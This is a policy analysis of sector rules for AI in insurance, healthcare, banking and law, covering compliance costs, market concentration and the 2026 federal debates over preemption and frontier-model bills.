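Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, have criticised AI exclusions as too broad. Courts often interpret the phrase "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse a claim in which AI played only a small part, such as writing the first draft of a faulty instruction leaflet. A business may not know which of its programs contain generative AI. Insurers reply, reasonably, that one faulty model can injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once, whereas they rely on most policyholders not having a loss in the same year.

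That concern is hard to reconcile with the mutual insurers' statement to the NAIC that AI is a tool like a calculator, since no one has needed a standard exclusion for calculators. The two positions come from different bodies and concern different questions. Still, commissioners who receive both can fairly ask why insurers' own AI needs no new rules if existing policies are too generous in covering everyone else's.

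Specialist cover may improve safety more than exclusions do. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells policies that pay when an AI model performs worse than its maker promised, and it examines the model before insuring it. A vendor that wants this cover must provide test results, and better results may lower its premium. So far, this cover works best for products with a narrow task and a measurable error rate.

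### Duties that stop before the model

Most of these rules take effect when someone uses a model for a particular job. They apply directly to a frontier developer when it does that job itself, for example by building a pricing model for insurers or offering a chatbot to patients. Liability laws and the EU's documentation duties also apply to it directly. Otherwise, American sector rules on audits, data handling, security incidents and model changes bind the developer only if a customer has enough bargaining power to put them in a contract.

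Under the July draft, a registered vendor must report material modifications to its model, but it may not know about them in time. If a frontier developer updates the underlying model, the roof-score vendor may notice only when its scores begin to drift. A contract that requires the developer to give advance notice, or lets the vendor stay on the old version while it tests the new one, would help more than another attestation.

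The sector rules do not cover the main decisions about development: which data to train on, how to protect a finished model from theft, what dangerous abilities to test for, and when to withhold a release. A hospital can check whether a model summarises its notes accurately, but it has no practical way to find out whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its trade association has little reason to ask, because its members would not be liable. The EU AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In the United States, several federal bills would add evaluations before release, but Congress has passed none of them.

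## Whether sector rules favour the largest AI developers

Sector rules place few direct duties on frontier developers, but they help determine which companies can sell AI to insurers, banks, hospitals and law firms. If a rule drives out small vendors, their customers may move to large vendors or buy directly from a frontier developer. Large vendors and frontier developers increasingly compete, so a rule that entrenches one group may hurt the other.

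### How a fixed cost becomes an advantage

The argument that sector rules entrench large developers starts with the cost of compliance. Documentation, audits and registration cost a small vendor about as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small vendor's revenue. Buyers who are accountable for their suppliers then prefer companies that already have a certificate, a registration or a file that satisfied an examiner. Those companies win more contracts and use the data and money they gain to improve their products, which puts their rivals further behind.

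Suppose two vendors each charge $50,000 a year per customer for similar software. One has 10 customers and annual revenue of $500,000, and the other has 1,000 customers and annual revenue of $50 million. A new standard costs each of them $150,000 a year for paperwork and an outside audit, which is 30 percent of the small vendor's revenue and 0.3 percent of the large one's. To recover the money, the small vendor would have to charge each customer another $15,000 a year, compared with $150 for the large one.

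The example assumes that each vendor sells one product and both face the same requirements. A vendor with twenty products may have to document all of them. A standard can also set lighter requirements for small firms or low-risk tools, as the banks' framework does with its stages.

### Evidence from medicine, law and banking

The argument is most developed in medicine. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, by a health lawyer and an investor who advises medical technology companies, applies it to the FDA's rules for AI. It cites estimates that a digital health start-up should plan for $75,000 to $250,000 in basic regulatory and security costs, and for more than $500,000 if its product needs FDA clearance. Costs that high could stop a company that has only just raised its first funding. However, the estimates come from unnamed industry analyses and concern federal regulation, which requires much more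 than most association drafts.

Hospitals have become more careful buyers. In a December 2025 survey that CPI cites, 84 percent of the healthcare organisations that responded had a committee to oversee AI. Such committees could favour vendors with long compliance records, but the survey did not show which vendors they chose. The Coalition for Health AI's failed testing scheme is evidence against such an advantage. A voluntary certificate protects established firms only if buyers care about it, and few vendors sought the coalition's approval when hospitals did not insist on it.

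The market for electronic health records is already concentrated. More than 40 percent of American acute care hospitals use Epic, and Epic and Oracle Health together hold more than half of the hospital market. Both companies have built AI into their record systems, and a hospital that uses those features avoids a new contract and a new round of checks. Rules on AI may therefore strengthen Epic's position, but they did not create it, since hospitals would find it expensive to replace their record systems even without such rules.

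CPI also cites figures showing that deals above $100 million made up 42 percent of digital health funding in 2025, and that without the nine companies that raised the most, total funding would have been lower than in 2024. Investment was therefore concentrated in a few companies, but some of them may be young companies challenging the incumbents, so the figures are weak evidence of entrenchment.

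Regulation that favours large vendors will not necessarily give patients safer products. A 2025 study of AI medical devices, also cited by CPI, found that publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices on the market but accounted for more than 90 percent of recall events. Their devices may be more widely used, which would expose more faults. Even so, hospitals take a risk if they treat a vendor's size as proof of quality.

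Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has grown quickly despite bar associations' advice that lawyers investigate their vendors. It started in 2022 with early backing from OpenAI's investment fund, and by December 2025 investors valued it at $8 billion. The two big legal publishers had far more customers and content, but that didn't keep Harvey out of the market. Its success is weaker evidence that companies without such wealthy backers can do the same, because a firm that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars can also pay for security audits.

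The market for core banking software was concentrated long before the banking industry published its AI framework. Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry run the core systems that most American banks use for accounts and payments. Like Epic's customers, banks may find it easiest to get AI from a supplier they have already checked. The framework was published only in February 2026, so any effect on suppliers' market shares would still be hard to detect.

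The evidence for the first step is stronger than for the other two. Compliance does burden small vendors more, but existing contracts, switching costs and access to capital explain much of the concentration in these markets. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these factors from those of association-written rules.

### What small vendors gain from a common standard

The example of the two vendors leaves out what they spent before the standard existed. Without a standard, each customer sends its own questionnaire about security, training data and testing. If answering each one costs a vendor $5,000 in staff time, every vendor spends 10 percent of its revenue on questionnaires, whatever its size. The table adds a medium-sized vendor and shows total compliance costs as a share of revenue.

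| Vendor | Questionnaires only | Standard added to the questionnaires | Standard replaces 80 percent of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 customers | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| 100 customers | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 customers | 10% | 10.3% | 2.3% |

If customers keep sending their own questionnaires, the standard adds a cost for every vendor and hurts the smallest most. If customers accept the standard instead, vendors save $4,000 per customer, so any vendor with at least 38 customers saves money overall. The medium-sized vendor, which is the most likely challenger to the large one, halves its costs. The newest vendor is still worse off, but a version of the standard that cost $30,000 a year instead of $150,000 would solve that problem by reducing the vendor's total cost to 8 percent of revenue.

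A standard helps small vendors mainly when it replaces other requests from their customers. The Cyber Risk Institute's Profile saved banks work in a similar way, and the NAIC's planned registry could do the same for insurers' vendors, although insurers would still have to do their own checks.

A standard can also help a small vendor show that its product works. Hospitals know little about a new company, so they may guess its quality from its size. For example, buyers might believe that 90 percent of large vendors' tools work well but only 60 percent of small vendors' tools do. If an independent test passes 95 percent of good tools and 20 percent of bad ones, then 57 good tools and 8 bad ones would pass out of every 100 from small vendors. Buyers could then be about 88 percent confident (57 out of 65) in a small vendor's tool that passed, close to the 90 percent they assumed for large vendors'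 tools.

This works only if vendors cannot hide failed tests, which BeeKeeperAI's service allowed them to do. If each vendor may take the test three times and publish only a pass, nearly all the good tools will pass at least once, but so will about half of the bad ones. A buyer's confidence that a tool with a published pass is good then falls to about 75 percent.

Small deployers benefit from a common standard too. A large vendor can ignore one credit union's request for test results, but would find it harder to ignore the same request from a thousand. An association can write that request once and spare each member the cost of a lawyer. An agreement among members to boycott a vendor could violate antitrust law, but they can publish the same list of questions and decide separately whom to buy from. Joint requests are less effective against a frontier developer that earns most of its money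 from other industries.

Rules may also create a market for compliance services. CPI mentions predictions that specialist firms will handle regulation for small developers, but says it is unclear whether these firms will appear quickly enough to prevent consolidation.

### Rules that divide developers from sector vendors

A frontier developer can profit when a sector vendor succeeds. Epic has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft since 2023, so a hospital that chooses Epic's AI over a start-up's may be paying for OpenAI's technology. But the developer may prefer a market with many small vendors, because a dominant vendor could demand lower prices or switch to another model.

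Developers also sell directly to these industries. In February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell sharply after Anthropic released a legal add-on for its Claude assistant. Investors evidently thought a developer could take business from the established vendors. A rule that makes direct sales harder would protect those vendors.

| Rule or proposal | Large sector vendor | Frontier developer |
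|---|---|---|
| The NAIC's July 2026 vendor framework | Has to document its pricing models and answer regulators | Probably outside the framework if it sells only a general-purpose model |
| New York's bill on chatbots that give professional advice | Liable for a chatbot it operates | Exempt when it licenses a model to others, liable for its own chatbot |
| The AMA's demand for a physician's direction | Can sell tools to physicians | Cannot offer autonomous care directly to patients |
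| The AMA's policy on liability for autonomous AI | Carries insurance and pays for the system's failures | Pays only if it built the system or its contract with the vendor requires it |
| Federal audits of frontier models | No duty unless it trains such models | Pays for the audits and gives auditors access |

The rules in the first and fourth rows favour a developer that supplies other companies rather than selling directly. The rule in the third protects vendors that sell to professionals. None of the sector rules favours frontier developers in every role, and the overall effect on a company such as OpenAI depends on how much it sells through vendors and how much it sells directly.

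### Developers in sector bodies and in Congress

Frontier developers have been more involved in rule-making in some sectors than in others. Google and Microsoft were early partners in the Coalition for Health AI, and Microsoft lobbied the NAIC on its vendor framework. But the banks' sector council lists no frontier developer, and lawyers fill most of the seats on bar associations' committees.

Joint projects give developers another way to influence practice. OpenAI helped run the Nairobi clinic study, for example, and physicians' associations and regulators can now cite its results when they discuss how much supervision AI needs. Such studies are useful, and many would not happen without a developer's money. But developers choose which projects to support, and small vendors can rarely afford a trial that large.

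Developers put more effort into laws about the models themselves. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October 2026. The bill would let the government block the release of any model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. AI companies would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely.

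Anthropic had been promoting these ideas since June, while the Trump administration was rejecting calls for more oversight. A company that asks for a power to block releases, including its own, is not simply seeking weak rules. It might still gain an advantage, because a developer that already tests its models and works with outside evaluators has less to change than a rival that does not. Yandle's Baptists, who support a rule on principle, and his bootleggers, who profit from it, could both support this bill, and Anthropic could belong to both groups.

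The bill would do little for deployers. Its thresholds concern catastrophes, so it would not require Anthropic to tell a hospital how well a model reads scans, or to warn an insurer's vendor before an update. A House draft published in June had already used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so their appearance in a later law would not show that Anthropic had put them there.

### The June 2026 House draft

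That House draft also revived a dispute over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found no sign by June that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

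Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development for a period of three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people offer and use AI systems after their release.

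In exchange, frontier developers would take on federal duties modelled closely on laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft covers only developers with annual revenue above $50 million, and only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed auditor every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

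The revenue limits partly address a concern Ball raised in 2025, that a fixed threshold for models soon covers far more than the frontier because computing gets cheaper and smaller firms catch up. Under the June draft, a small company could cross the computing threshold without facing the same costs as OpenAI. But revenue does not measure danger, so a start-up with wealthy investors and no sales could train a very capable model and have no obligations under the frontier rules.

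Most of the sector rules would survive because they concern the use of AI, as do Texas's law on insurers' AI, Illinois's limits on AI therapy and the duties bar associations set for lawyers. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from use. A state chatbot law, for example, might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. The NAIC's vendor framework raises a similar problem because it controls which AI products insurers may use through questions about how vendors developed them.

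Deployers would also lose some information. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Banks have wanted this kind of disclosure from their AI suppliers.

*US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for large technology companies, praised the draft. Public Citizen objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said it would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a federal maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*,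 Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

### Insurance and the defence of state law

The NAIC opposes federal preemption more firmly than any of the private associations that lobby it. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, a March 2026 brief by Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, argues that a moratorium would create regulatory gaps and limit states' power to enforce their laws against unfair discrimination. Insurance Business' *Insurance commissioners urge senate to reconsider proposed state AI rules* reports that, when the Senate was considering the 2025 moratorium, the commissioners asked it to remove or amend the provision, or at least exempt insurance. After the December 2025 executive order, the NAIC asked the administration to affirm that states regulate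 AI in insurance.

The commissioners have an unusually strong legal argument against federal preemption. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, courts may not read a federal law as overriding state insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) adds that an executive agency cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress. A general AI statute might therefore leave state insurance rules in place, although Congress could override them by saying so clearly. The vendor framework is less certain to be protected, because a court would first have to decide whether supervising a data company counts as regulating insurance.

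The commissioners also have a stake in the outcome, because preemption would reduce their own authority. They may still be right about the gaps, since no federal insurance regulator was ready to take over their work when Congress was debating the 2025 moratorium.

Parts of the insurance industry sided with the state regulators. In June 2025, the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents asked senators to reject the moratorium and praised the regulators' local expertise, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PIA urges Senate to reject 10-Year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025). The next month, Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) described the wider industry as opposed. Insurers already knew the state regulators and had helped soften their bulletin, so they had reason to prefer state regulation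 to an unknown federal system.

### Banks, physicians, hospitals and lawyers

In August 2026, the American Bankers Association told members of the House Financial Services Committee that Congress should create a national framework for AI in finance that preempts state laws (*ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services*, 2026). It had earlier asked for "strong preemption of state requirements" in a letter to the White House's science office, quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*.

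The bankers also want the new federal rules to avoid duplicating banks' existing duties. In a letter on data privacy, SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms, and other financial associations asked for a federal standard to replace state laws on privacy and automated decisions. They said they had urged Congress to exempt all financial institutions from an earlier privacy bill because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law that protects financial customers' data, already covered them. If Congress granted both requests, neither the state laws nor the new federal standard would apply to them. Banks would answer mainly to their existing supervisors, whose April 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI.

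Banks and frontier developers both want one national rule, but for different activities. The June draft would preempt laws on building models, whereas banks mostly need relief from laws on using them. Banks and developers also disagree about competition. The American Bankers Association wants every company that offers financial services to follow the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and to be supervised in a similar way to banks. A developer whose assistant began managing customers' money could then face a bank's obligations.

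The other professions' interests have to be inferred from the rules they have sought. State medical societies won their laws on insurers' use of AI in state legislatures. A federal law that overrode state rules on the use of AI would threaten those laws, but one that overrode only state rules on AI development would not. Physicians also want developers to pay when an autonomous system harms a patient, and few developers would welcome that requirement in a national law.

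Lawyers depend even more on state authority, and a broad preemption law could let chatbots give legal advice in every state at once. Hospitals' interests are more mixed. A chain with hospitals in ten states would save money under a single national rule, but hospitals also rely on the information that states make developers disclose.

A law that preempts only state rules on AI development would be the easiest compromise for developers to offer these groups. Each group could keep most of the state rules that protect its members, and developers would be free of the state laws that affect them most. Deployers that need information from developers would be worse off, and so would the public if the federal replacement were weak.

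### The federal bills of December 2026

Congress moved away from that compromise in the second half of 2026. Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and its sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size and are meant for only a handful of companies. By contrast, a draft by Senate negotiators in September would have overridden state AI laws, while also letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

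*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that there were three serious proposals by 4 December, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.
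- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

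These bills would let states keep stricter rules, so the NAIC, the medical societies and the bars would have little reason to oppose them on that ground. Banks would not get the single national rule they want. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause comes closest to the physicians' position, but the Act is still a discussion draft, and the AMA's policy also covers ordinary errors in diagnosis.

The bills could still affect competition among developers. An approval process costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue, just as a certificate costs a small vendor a larger share, and delays hurt a company with one model more than a company with ten. Limiting the duties to the largest developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to do, would reduce these disadvantages.

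Approval under the MONITOR Act could also affect sales in the four industries. A hospital or bank might take it as a general sign of quality and prefer an approved developer's model to a smaller company's specialised one. Approval would mean the model had passed a review for severe dangers, which is little help to a hospital that needs to know how often the model misreads scans.
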